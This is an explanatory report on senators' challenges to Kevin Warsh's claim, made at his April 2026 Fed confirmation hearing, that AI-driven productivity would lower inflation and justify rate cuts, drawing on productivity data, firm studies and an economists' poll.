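# Senators' doubts about Kevin Warsh's AI productivity argument at his April 2026 confirmation hearing

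## The April 2026 hearing and Warsh's argument about AI and interest rates

On 21 April 2026 the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Kevin Warsh, President Donald Trump's nominee to chair the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Warsh had argued for months that artificial intelligence would make the American economy more productive and help hold inflation down. Many reporters and investors took this as a case for lower interest rates, and at the hearing senators of both parties challenged his argument. The Senate later confirmed him. By November 2026 many of his Fed colleagues were signaling support for further rate increases, as Rugaber reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026).

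### The nominee and the committee

Warsh sat on the Fed's Board of Governors from 2006 to 2011, through the financial crisis. He then worked with the investor Stanley Druckenmiller and at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. As a governor he was known as a "hawk", someone who leans toward higher interest rates to restrain inflation. Trump announced on 30 January 2026 that he would nominate Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell, whose term as chair ended in May (Grabenstein, *What economic experts think about Trump's choice of Kevin Warsh*, 2026).

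The Senate must confirm a Fed chair, and the Banking Committee questions the nominee before the full Senate votes. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, asked each senator to keep to about five minutes. Rev's *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*, a commercial transcript of the session, shows several of Warsh's answers on AI breaking off because time had run out. Scott gave senators until noon the next day to submit written questions for the record, and gave Warsh until the afternoon of 23 April to answer them.

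Most of the session dealt with other subjects, chiefly Warsh's investments and his independence from the president. In December, Trump had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted rates at 1% or lower within a year. He had also written on social media, "Anyone who disagrees with me will never be the Fed chairman!", according to Fortune (2026). On the morning of the hearing, he told CNBC that he would be disappointed if the new chair did not cut rates right away. Warsh testified that Trump had never asked him to commit to any decision on rates. Trump had said much the same to reporters on the day he announced the nomination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Picks a Reinvented Warsh to Lead the Federal Reserve*.

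Economic conditions made a rate cut look difficult. The Fed's main interest rate was in a range of 3.5 to 3.75%. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was about 3% on the index the Fed prefers, against a target of 2%. Warsh agreed with Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that inflation had exceeded the target for five years. GlobeSt (2026) noted in February that Fed officials had projected only one quarter-point cut for 2026. In March, Fed officials voted 11 to 1 to leave rates unchanged. Stephen Miran, whose seat Warsh was to take, cast the only vote for a cut, and Fortune (2026) described a larger group that wanted the Fed to start considering increases.

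Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, withheld his support for a reason unrelated to economics. The Justice Department was investigating Powell over the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings, and Tillis considered the investigation bogus and a threat to the Fed's independence. He used his five minutes to explain that he would not vote for Warsh, whose credentials he called impeccable, until prosecutors dropped it.

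AI came up in several exchanges. In one, Senator Pete Ricketts asked how the Fed would prepare for the misuse of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in banks' systems. Warsh promised to do "a lot". The other exchanges were about prices, interest rates and jobs, and understanding them requires a little monetary economics.

### How the Fed uses interest rates

Congress has charged the Fed with keeping prices stable and employment at its maximum. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) pursues both goals by steering the federal funds rate (the "policy rate"), at which banks lend to one another overnight. The chair has one of the committee's 12 votes. When the FOMC raises the policy rate, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. A cut has the opposite effects. Warsh told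 senators that a decision might take six, nine or 12 months to reach the real economy.

Whether a given amount of spending pushes up prices depends on how much the economy can produce. Economists use the term potential output for the most it can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is the distance between that and what it actually produces:

output gap = (actual output − potential output) ÷ potential output × 100

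If actual output is 101 and potential output is 100, the output gap is +1%, and inflation tends to rise. If potential output then grows to 102 while actual output stays at 101, the gap becomes about −1%, and the pressure on prices eases without a cut in spending.

Potential output grows over the long run mainly because labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grows. Potential output is roughly the hours people can work multiplied by productivity, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If hours grow 0.5% a year and productivity grows 2%, potential output grows about 2.5%. If productivity growth rises to 3%, potential output grows about 3.5%. Warsh made this kind of claim when he said in his opening statement that America's growth potential "is rising as we sit here today".

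Interest rate decisions also depend on the neutral rate, often written r*, which is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. With inflation at 3%, a policy rate of 3.5 to 3.75% is 0.5 to 0.75% after inflation. That restrains the economy if the neutral rate is zero but mildly stimulates it if the neutral rate is 1%. Economists can't observe the neutral rate or potential output directly, and they often revise their estimates of both years later, so two members of the FOMC can look at the same data and disagree about whether policy is tight.

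### What Warsh had said about AI

Warsh was making a version of the argument by 17 July 2025. He told CNBC that day that AI could lower costs in the long run, that this was a golden opportunity, and that he worried the Fed could not see it, according to notes in investingLive's *Kevin Warsh* (2025).

Warsh put the point more firmly in a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*. He wrote that "AI will be a significant disinflationary force", meaning that it would tend to lower the rate of inflation, and that the Fed should discard its forecast of weak growth with inflation well above target. He expected productivity gains to raise real take-home wages substantially, and said one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would double living standards within a generation. That holds only if the extra point is added to existing growth. Living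 standards double in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, compared with 35 years at 2%. Growth of 1% a year would raise them by only about 28% over 25 years.

Before the hearing, Warsh told Sadi Khan, the chief executive of the financial technology company Aven, in an interview that AI was "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and could prove "structurally disinflationary", as the internet had been. CNN reported both remarks in *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026). "Structurally" implies a lasting change in how the economy sets prices, rather than a temporary dip like the one a fall in oil prices would bring.

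Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026) quotes the remark about a bet at greater length. Warsh argued that official statistics lag behind events. The economy might already be growing faster without the productivity figures showing it, and a central banker who waited for the figures would decide too late. Policymakers would have to rely partly on anecdotes. "So they're going to have to make a bet," he said, on whether the economy was becoming much more productive and on what to do about it. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester closely paraphrased this at the hearing, telling him he had said central bankers "must make a bet".

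Sources disagree on the date of this interview. Market Realist gives 30 January 2026, the day Trump announced his choice, but GlobeSt gives 4 December 2025, and CNN also places it in December. The earlier date is more plausible, and it matters somewhat because Warsh was then still a candidate for the job, less than a week from meeting Trump at the White House.

In these sources, Warsh had not said that AI gives the Fed a reason to cut rates. The CNN reporter inferred a clear path to lower rates from his remarks. Fortune reported his view that AI would raise productivity and reduce inflation, but itself added that lower inflation would allow the Fed to lower rates. The Stanford Review likewise reasoned that his expectation of disinflation "suggests Warsh favors lower rates". The historical example he gave Khan is not quite an argument for cuts either, since he praised Alan Greenspan's Fed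 of the 1990s for holding off on rate increases.

The op-ed's explicit argument for lower rates rests on the Fed's balance sheet, the bonds it bought during and after the 2008 crisis, which totaled about $6.7 trillion by the time of the hearing. Buying bonds tends to hold long-term borrowing costs down. Warsh argued that if the Fed shrank its holdings, it could offset the effect with a lower policy rate, which would do more for households and small businesses. He repeated this argument several times at the hearing.

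Still, it was fair to infer that Warsh saw AI as a reason to cut rates. He favored lower rates, thought AI would pull inflation down, and wanted policymakers to act on that judgment before the data confirmed it. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, went further and wrote that Warsh had based much of his case for cuts on an AI boom. Kedia is a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sympathizes with most of Warsh's other plans. But when Senator John Kennedy put the full argument to Warsh at the hearing, from AI to rate cuts, Warsh replied that this was not how he would characterize it. This section therefore presents the argument as his critics and supporters debated it, and includes Warsh's own words where they are relevant.

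### From output per hour to a lower interest rate

Warsh argues that AI lets people produce more in an hour, so the labor cost of each unit of output grows more slowly. Firms would then have smaller cost increases to pass on and would raise prices less, and lower inflation would allow the Fed to cut interest rates.

The middle of the chain is simple arithmetic. Unit labor cost is hourly pay divided by output per hour, so, to a close approximation:

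growth in unit labor cost = growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour

If a worker earns $40 an hour and makes 20 units in that time, the labor cost is $2.00 per unit. Suppose pay then rises 4%, to $41.60. If productivity grows 2%, the worker makes 20.4 units an hour and each costs about $2.04, a rise of 2%. If productivity grows 3%, the worker makes 20.6 units and each costs about $2.02, a rise of 1%. The extra point of productivity growth lowers the growth of unit labor costs by one point. If prices follow costs, it also lowers inflation by one point, which in April 2026 was the full gap between 3% inflation and the Fed's target.

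Each step of the argument depends on an assumption that could prove wrong. The first is that AI will soon raise productivity substantially across the whole economy. Kedia collected estimates that differ by a factor of about twenty. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts the gain at no more than 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, and Goldman Sachs has projected 1.5. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both capital and labor. In the example, adding his estimate to 2% productivity growth would lower the growth of unit labor costs from 2% to 1.93%, a change too small for central bankers to notice. Aghion and Bunel's estimate would lower it to between 0.7% and 1.2%, and Goldman's to 0.5%.

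How soon AI raises productivity is a separate question from how much. Warsh told Khan that within a year the best companies would be doing unimaginable things, but also that "it'll probably be a while until that's broadly distributed". National productivity is an average, so if firms with a tenth of the country's working hours produce 5% more per hour and no others improve, it rises by about 0.5%.

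The example also holds pay growth at 4%. Suppose workers instead get the extra point of productivity growth as higher pay. Hourly pay then grows 5% and productivity 3%, so unit labor costs grow 2%, as they did before AI. Warsh promised both lower inflation and higher real wages, and the two are compatible, but the timing of pay increases matters. Real wages rise 3% whether pay grows 4% and prices 1%, or pay grows 5% and prices 2%, but inflation falls only in the first case. Warsh's remark to Khan that "productivity gains are the predecessor to wage gains", which GlobeSt quoted, suggests that costs would grow slowly for a while, until pay caught up.

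Firms then have to pass the saving on. They could keep it as profit, and Warsh himself expected the leading companies to "pick up margins and market share". A company that takes market share by undercutting its rivals pushes prices down, but one that widens its margins cuts prices by less than its costs have fallen, if at all. Labor is also only one of a firm's costs. Several Democrats spent their time at the hearing on tariffs and on fuel prices, which had jumped with the war in Iran. AI does little about either in the short run.

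Higher potential output narrows the output gap only if spending does not rise just as fast. Investment in data centers, chips and power supply for AI adds to spending, starting years before most of the productivity gains arrive. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, warned in February 2026 that this demand "could raise inflation temporarily" unless monetary policy offset it, GlobeSt reported.

The step from lower inflation to lower interest rates is probably the weakest in Warsh's argument, though it looks the safest. Once inflation is at 2% and the output gap is zero, the policy rate should equal the neutral rate plus 2%. With a neutral rate of 1%, the policy rate would be 3%, which would have allowed cuts of half to three quarters of a point from the level of April 2026. But a productivity boom can raise the neutral rate, because firms want to borrow more when investment returns are higher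 and households that expect to be richer save less. If the neutral rate rose to 1.75%, the policy rate should be 3.75%, the top of the existing range, and the Fed would have no reason to cut, even with inflation at 2%. Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, had made this point about the neutral rate before the hearing, according to Market Realist. Fed Governor Michael Barr said the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to Schwab's *Fed Watch*.

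It is odd to attach this chain to Warsh, because it treats inflation as a matter of wages and costs, and he rejects that account. In the op-ed he called it a "dogma" that inflation comes from an economy that grows too much and workers who earn too much, and at the hearing he told Ricketts that inflation comes from a government that prints and spends too much. On that view AI would lower inflation by another route, because the same money would buy more goods. If the money supply grows 5% a year and each dollar changes hands as often as before, output growth of 2% leaves inflation at 3%, and output growth of 3% lowers it to 2%.

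This route fits Warsh's beliefs better but offers less support for a rate cut. Lower rates encourage borrowing, which tends to make the money supply grow faster. If money growth rose from 5% to 6%, inflation would return to 3%. Kedia saw merit in letting cheaper production lower consumer prices, without monetary stimulus to offset the effect. But he described this as a long-run reform of the Fed's framework and did not think it justified a cut soon.

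### The senators' reaction

Semafor's *Senators question Warsh's case for rate cuts* (2026), published the same day, reported that senators from both parties shared economists' skepticism. It quoted Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, on AI "hype" and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, who said "I find it just implausible." It reported that Warsh doubled down, saying AI's boost to supply might be "considerably bigger" than its effect on demand. According to the transcript, he added a moment later, "We don't know that. We can't bank on that."

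In the full exchanges, senators raised several different doubts. Kennedy suspected that much of the talk about productivity came from people with stock to sell. Van Hollen used the word "implausible" only for the idea that, by the end of 2026, AI could justify a policy rate of 1% or less without pushing up prices. Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wanted to know what the Fed would do if the gains failed to arrive. Scott worried that production might go up while employment stayed flat. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had nearly the opposite complaint to Kennedy's. He thought some of his colleagues had not grasped how fast AI was moving, and he asked Warsh whether it could bring a shock to employment, especially in entry-level office jobs.

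## Kennedy's question whether AI productivity gains are hype

Senator John Kennedy raised AI in the last 68 seconds of his turn, after a series of questions that helped Warsh. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had called the nominee Trump's "sock puppet" in her opening statement, and Kennedy began by asking Warsh whether he would be anybody's sock puppet. Warsh said no. Kennedy then had him confirm that he would sell the assets he had promised to sell, and that the president had never asked him to commit to lower rates.

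Kennedy's last question, at 1:10:58 in Rev's transcript, was about Warsh's AI argument, which Kennedy said he had been hearing for months. As Kennedy summarized it, AI has already made workers so productive that firms can keep their prices unchanged, so inflation is no longer a problem and the Fed can cut rates. He asked whether Warsh really believed this "right now".

Warsh replied, "No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI." Kennedy countered that Warsh had said just that. Warsh pointed to other statements he had made, that this was the most disruptive moment in modern economic history and that AI, which he said was short for "American Ingenuity", was going to have a big effect. Kennedy expected the chairman to cut him off, so he interrupted before Warsh could say what AI would affect. He said he worried that a lot of the talk about AI and productivity was "a bunch of hype"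 from people hoping "to sell stock and an IPO", and advised Warsh to be careful. Warsh said "Yes", which may have been agreement or only politeness, and Kennedy's turn ended.

Some reports, including Semafor's, ended Kennedy's sentence at "sell stock", but InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'* (2026) kept the last three words, which mention an IPO, or initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The phrase is odd as transcribed, and Kennedy may well have said "in an IPO", which is easy to mishear. Either way, the words narrow his apparent target from anyone who owns technology shares to companies preparing to list, several of which were easy to name in April 2026.

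### What Warsh was denying

Kennedy's chain of reasoning had four steps, and Warsh's "no" did not make clear which he rejected. Warsh had certainly argued that more productive firms could hold their prices down. He had also come close to the first step that same day, when he testified that the economy's potential was already growing quickly, though he did not credit AI alone. He had never held the third step, since he regarded inflation as a problem, and less than a minute after Kennedy finished he agreed with Catherine Cortez Masto that it was a full point above target. In his published remarks, he stopped short of concluding that AI justified rate cuts.

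So the denial was accurate if Kennedy was asking about the whole chain, but evasive if he was asking what Warsh thought. Kennedy's paraphrase was also close to the interpretation of David Doyle, head of economics at the financial group Macquarie, who told InvestmentNews that Warsh's testimony suggested "an outlook for disinflation" because supply would grow faster than demand.

Warsh returned to AI about ten minutes after the exchange, when Senator Bill Hagerty asked how his experience would shape his leadership of the Fed. He said the AI that Kennedy had mentioned was nearing "something like escape velocity" and that the Fed needed to revisit its models. He said the technology could "over time" improve the price level and make the Fed's work on inflation easier, though it raised a question about employment. "Over time" is a fair reply to Kennedy's "right now", but it is a weaker claim than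 many investors had taken from Warsh's interviews.

### The people selling shares

Kennedy's worry combines two separate claims, that the people who promote AI benefit from doing so and that the productivity gains they describe are not real. Lisa Blunt Rochester later said she shared his worry.

Several AI companies had gone public or were preparing to by the time of the hearing. Two Chinese developers of language models, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, each raising more than half a billion dollars. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and in December the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare its own. SpaceX had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February and was also preparing to sell shares. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic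 unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) covered a protest against Anthropic in mid-November, when the company's offering was still to come.

A company that sells 5% of itself at a valuation of $1 trillion raises $50 billion. If investors become less excited and value it at $700 billion, the same stake raises $35 billion. The $15 billion difference depends on what investors believe about the company's future, and a belief that AI is about to transform the whole economy raises the valuation considerably.

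InvestmentNews reported that AI-related shares were climbing after Warsh's testimony, with Palantir up 2.9%, Alphabet 1.4% and Microsoft 1.3%. His televised praise of AI may have contributed, but a single day's trading proves little, and Alphabet and Microsoft barely beat the Nasdaq, which rose 1%.

By the autumn, investors had become less enthusiastic about AI stocks. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187 (Xinhua, 2026).

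The sell-off does not prove that Kennedy was right, because share prices and productivity measure different things. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect from the company and on how much they discount profits years away. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centers. None of these worries is a finding about output per hour. Some bad news for shareholders is even good for productivity. If competition forces AI companies to charge less, their profits fall, but businesses that use their products get them more cheaply.

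The internet boom is the obvious precedent, since it brought both a great deal of hype and real productivity gains. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many companies that had sold shares during the boom turned out to be worthless. Yet American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, through both the boom and the crash.

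The trouble with inferring the second claim from the first is that an interested party would say much the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose that an AI company about to sell shares would predict large productivity gains with 95% probability if they were coming, and with 90% probability if they were not. Someone who started out thinking the gains an even bet, and then heard the prediction, should now put their chance at

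95 ÷ (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

The prediction provides almost no evidence about whether the AI productivity gains are real. To show that they are unreal, Kennedy's argument would need the prediction to make them less likely, and it certainly does not. A promoter's enthusiasm is a reason to set aside the promoter's testimony and look for evidence elsewhere.

### Output per hour in 2025 and 2026

Official productivity statistics are the obvious place to look for these gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates output per hour each quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76% of GDP. It reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The figures below come from the 3 September and 8 December editions of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

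| Period | Growth in output per hour | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.0% | September 2026 |
| 2025 | 2.1% | September 2026 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | September 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | December 2026 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% | December 2026 |

Productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. That is the strongest single figure for answering Kennedy, but the rest of the table offers Warsh less support. Productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although businesses were using more AI. Growth was also very slow around the time of the hearing, at 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September estimates.

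Over the longer period from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.3% a year. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947. Nearly half of the period since 2019 had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't be the whole explanation for the recovery in productivity growth.

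The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour but does not try to explain why it changes, so the figures don't establish whether AI caused the recent gains. The Bureau's technical notes list technology as one of many influences, along with capital investment, the use of existing capacity, the organization of production, managerial skill and workers' effort.

The business cycle alone can change measured productivity growth considerably. A hotel needs about the same number of people at the front desk whether it is half full or full, so its output per hour rises when guests return, even if its staff work no better than before. The same happens across the economy when sales pick up faster than hiring. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not grow. Haver Analytics' *Productivity* (2026) attributed the weaker productivity growth of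 the previous three quarters to slow growth in output.

The business cycle becomes a less convincing explanation if firms keep producing more with the same hours of work for several years. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, thought the trend indicated "an emerging structural shift". It listed efficiency gains, better allocation of existing workers and early effects of AI as possible causes, but did not choose among them.

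Investment complicates matters further, because workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment to work with. Economists separate this effect from the rest with a rule of thumb:

growth in output per hour ≈ (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in efficiency

If capital earns 40% of national income and the stock of capital per hour worked grows by 2.5% a year, investment adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth. The AI build-out is a very large investment program, so it could raise measured productivity simply by adding capital, before AI makes anyone's work more efficient. When productivity jumped in the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the rise to heavy business investment in AI. The quarterly data can establish little more than that the two happened together.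 Almost a year later, Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, still described significant gains from AI spending as something economists and policymakers expected.

Official productivity estimates can also change substantially after they are first published. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate on 5 November. Five weeks later the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the figure to 4.9%, almost entirely because it had raised its estimate of business output. It had already raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. It had lowered the first-quarter figure, which Quartz (2026) attributed to weaker investment and consumer spending.

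Estimates of hours worked are uncertain, as are estimates of output. The Productivity Institute recorded initial productivity growth of 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025, but by September 2026 the official figure was 2.5%. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters without changing its estimates of output. The revision raised measured productivity because people had worked less than previously estimated.

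These statistics can also be used to check the second link in Kennedy's chain, that productive companies don't have to raise prices. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September estimates. The price of businesses' output, not counting purchased inputs, rose by 5.0%. Labor receives a little over half of the income from that output, so labor costs account for less than one percentage point of the increase. The rest went to profits, interest, depreciation, taxes such as tariffs, and other claims on firms' income.

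A good part of it went to profits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in December that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, while labor cost per unit fell 0.8%. Tariffs and higher fuel prices make 2026 an unusual year, and a price index for business output is not the same as consumer inflation. Even so, firms had the kind of labor savings that Warsh's argument requires, and on average they did not pass them on to customers.

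### Studies of workers and firms

National averages can't isolate AI's effect, so economists compare people or firms that use AI with similar ones that don't. The results vary considerably with the kind of work.

One of the clearest productivity gains from AI has been in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing agents who had the tool with those who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats and raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The data come from 2020 and 2021, so the assistant used a language model that is primitive by current standards.

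One randomized trial, however, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

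That last result bears on Kennedy's argument in a way he probably did not intend, because these developers had no shares to sell and were still wrong about their own work by about 40 percentage points. Exaggerated reports of AI's benefits can come from honest users as well as promoters, which makes them harder to discount.

METR tried to repeat the trial later in 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for newcomers. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR also suspected they were too low, because many developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what programmers could do with AI by the time Kennedy spoke, let alone by December 2026.

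Individual gains may never reach a firm's accounts, so it also helps to look at surveys and accounts of whole firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These are opinions, and the METR trial showed that people can overestimate how much AI helps them, but most of these executives claimed surprisingly little.

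In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI raised European adopters' output per hour by about 4%, with larger benefits for firms that also invested in software, data or training. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's benefits. The economists instead used adoption among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI. This method assumes that American adoption affects European productivity only through European adoption, which is plausible but hard to test.

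A 4% gain is worthwhile but would barely show up in the national statistics. If American firms that adopted AI also gained 4%, and they accounted for a quarter of all working hours, national output per hour would be about 1% higher. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. If the adopters accounted for half of all hours, it would add about two thirds of a point.

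In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, the Bureau revised that to 2.4%. This routine revision of 0.3 percentage points was about as large as the lower figure for the effect that Warsh and his critics were arguing over.

### Fast progress and slower use

AI systems' abilities have changed much faster than these studies can measure. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had scored 41.3%.

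AI agents went from succeeding at one in 40 of these projects to two in five within 13 months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is all hype. Executives looking back over three years in early 2026 could not have been describing this improvement, because AI agents would have failed at nearly all of these projects for most of that time.

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is rising only gradually. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey (2026) found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than the year before. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, since a firm might pass its savings to customers or staff, but a large increase in output per hour would usually show up in a company's accounts.

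Both can be true because a benchmark can measure a new model within days of its release, while a firm has to choose a use for it, connect it to its own records, decide who checks the results and often reorganize the work around it. Warsh allowed for some delay, predicting at the hearing that in two years people would call AI business capital expenditure, and in three years "just ordinary business".

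Kennedy's warning is strongest as advice about evidence. His words "right now" were also well supported, since in April 2026 productivity was growing slowly and nobody could show that AI had raised it across the economy. If he meant that people with shares to sell had invented the gains, he was wrong. Support agents had already achieved some gains with a tool from 2020, and the systems of late 2026 can do far more.

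The advice is particularly apt for Warsh because he is willing to act partly on anecdotes. The people with the most anecdotes about AI are those who build, sell or invest in it. If the Fed acts before the statistics are clear, it needs to hear from the firms that buy AI, including those that tried it and noticed no difference.

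## Van Hollen's doubt that AI could justify much lower rates within a year

Chris Van Hollen, who questioned Warsh just before Kennedy did, doubted that AI could add enough to the economy's capacity by December to make a very large rate cut harmless. He began by questioning Warsh's motives (1:00:42 in Rev's transcript). After the 2008 crisis, with unemployment very high, Warsh had worried that the Fed would raise rates too late. Now, with prices too high, Warsh favored lower rates, a view that Van Hollen said "conveniently aligns with the president who nominated you."

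Van Hollen first sought Warsh's agreement on the standard view of how the Fed sets rates. He read out a description by Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed while Warsh was a governor, in which the Fed lowers rates when a weak economy is its main worry and raises them when the economy is overheating. Warsh said he agreed "generally", but that the supply side of the economy was changing dramatically. Van Hollen said "Wow" after Warsh added that Bernanke's account depended on the economy's potential, which Warsh thought was "growing quite quickly".

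Warsh's answer was better than the "Wow" suggests. If potential output has outgrown spending, the Fed can encourage some spending at little risk. But Warsh didn't indicate how much potential output had grown, so his answer could support a cut of a quarter point or three points.

Van Hollen then turned to the 1% rate that Trump had asked for. He asked whether a central bank would typically push prices up if it cut its rate from 3.5% to 1% or lower in an economy with decent growth and no recession.

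Warsh did not answer. He first said that he didn't believe in forward guidance, the practice of telling the public in advance what a central bank expects to do. Van Hollen replied that he was asking what a cut would do, not whether Warsh would make one. Warsh then said that the Fed had two tools, interest rates and its balance sheet, and that it was "hard for me to isolate one variable" without discussing the other. He began to say "But generally", but Van Hollen spoke over him, so it is unclear from the transcript whether Warsh was about to agree.

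The point about two tools has some merit, since selling bonds would offset part of a rate cut. But economists often isolate one variable by assuming the others don't change. Warsh could have answered on that assumption and then explained what shrinking the balance sheet would change.

Van Hollen brought up AI only after that. He cited a *Financial Times* report that economists had rejected Warsh's claim, and said "I find it just implausible" that AI would raise productivity so much by the end of the year that the Fed could cut rates to below 1% without raising prices. The transcript garbles the end of his sentence as "you can't tell me that that would very likely increase prices", which is the reverse of his point. He presumably said "wouldn't".

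Van Hollen doubted that AI could justify cutting rates by about two and a half points within about eight months. Someone who expected AI to double productivity growth for the next decade could share that doubt. Press reports that quoted only the word "implausible" made him sound like a skeptic about AI itself.

### Warsh's reply about lags

Scott let Warsh reply briefly after Van Hollen's time ran out. Warsh said monetary policy works with "long and variable lags", and that a decision made that day would probably reach the real economy six, nine or 12 months later. He said this made it hard to judge policy by immediate results, which was his "only concern" about how Van Hollen had framed the question. Taken literally, that is close to a concession, because he disputed only the timetable.

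By Warsh's figures, a rate cut takes six to twelve months to reach the economy. Lowering the rate to 1% by the end of 2026 would have meant a series of cuts, and the last, in December, would have reached the economy between June and December 2027. The relevant test is therefore how much AI will have added to potential output by the second half of 2027, which gives it about 20 months from the hearing instead of eight. Many economists think prices respond later than spending does, which would give AI a little longer still.

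Van Hollen's deadline was therefore too early. But he had asked whether a cut would push up prices, and the lag affects only when it would. Given this reply, Warsh also needs a forecast of AI's effects in 2027, and economists were asked for roughly that forecast in a poll two months earlier.

### The poll behind the headline

The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled academic economists in early February 2026, days after Trump announced the nomination. The panel included Jason Furman, Karen Dynan and James Stock of Harvard. Forty-five panelists gave their view of the "likely effects of the AI boom on PCE inflation", which is based on the Fed's preferred price index, and 44 gave their view of the boom's "likely overall effects" on the inflation-adjusted neutral rate (Clark Center, 2026). Both questions covered the two years to February 2028, long enough to allow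 for Warsh's lags.

GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the full breakdown of economists' views on inflation. The number of economists in the last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Expected effect of AI on PCE inflation | Share | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by more than 0.2 points | 13% | 6 |
| 0.2 points or less | 58% | 26 |
| Higher by up to 0.5 points | 24% | 11 |
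| Higher by at least 0.5 points | 4% | 2 |

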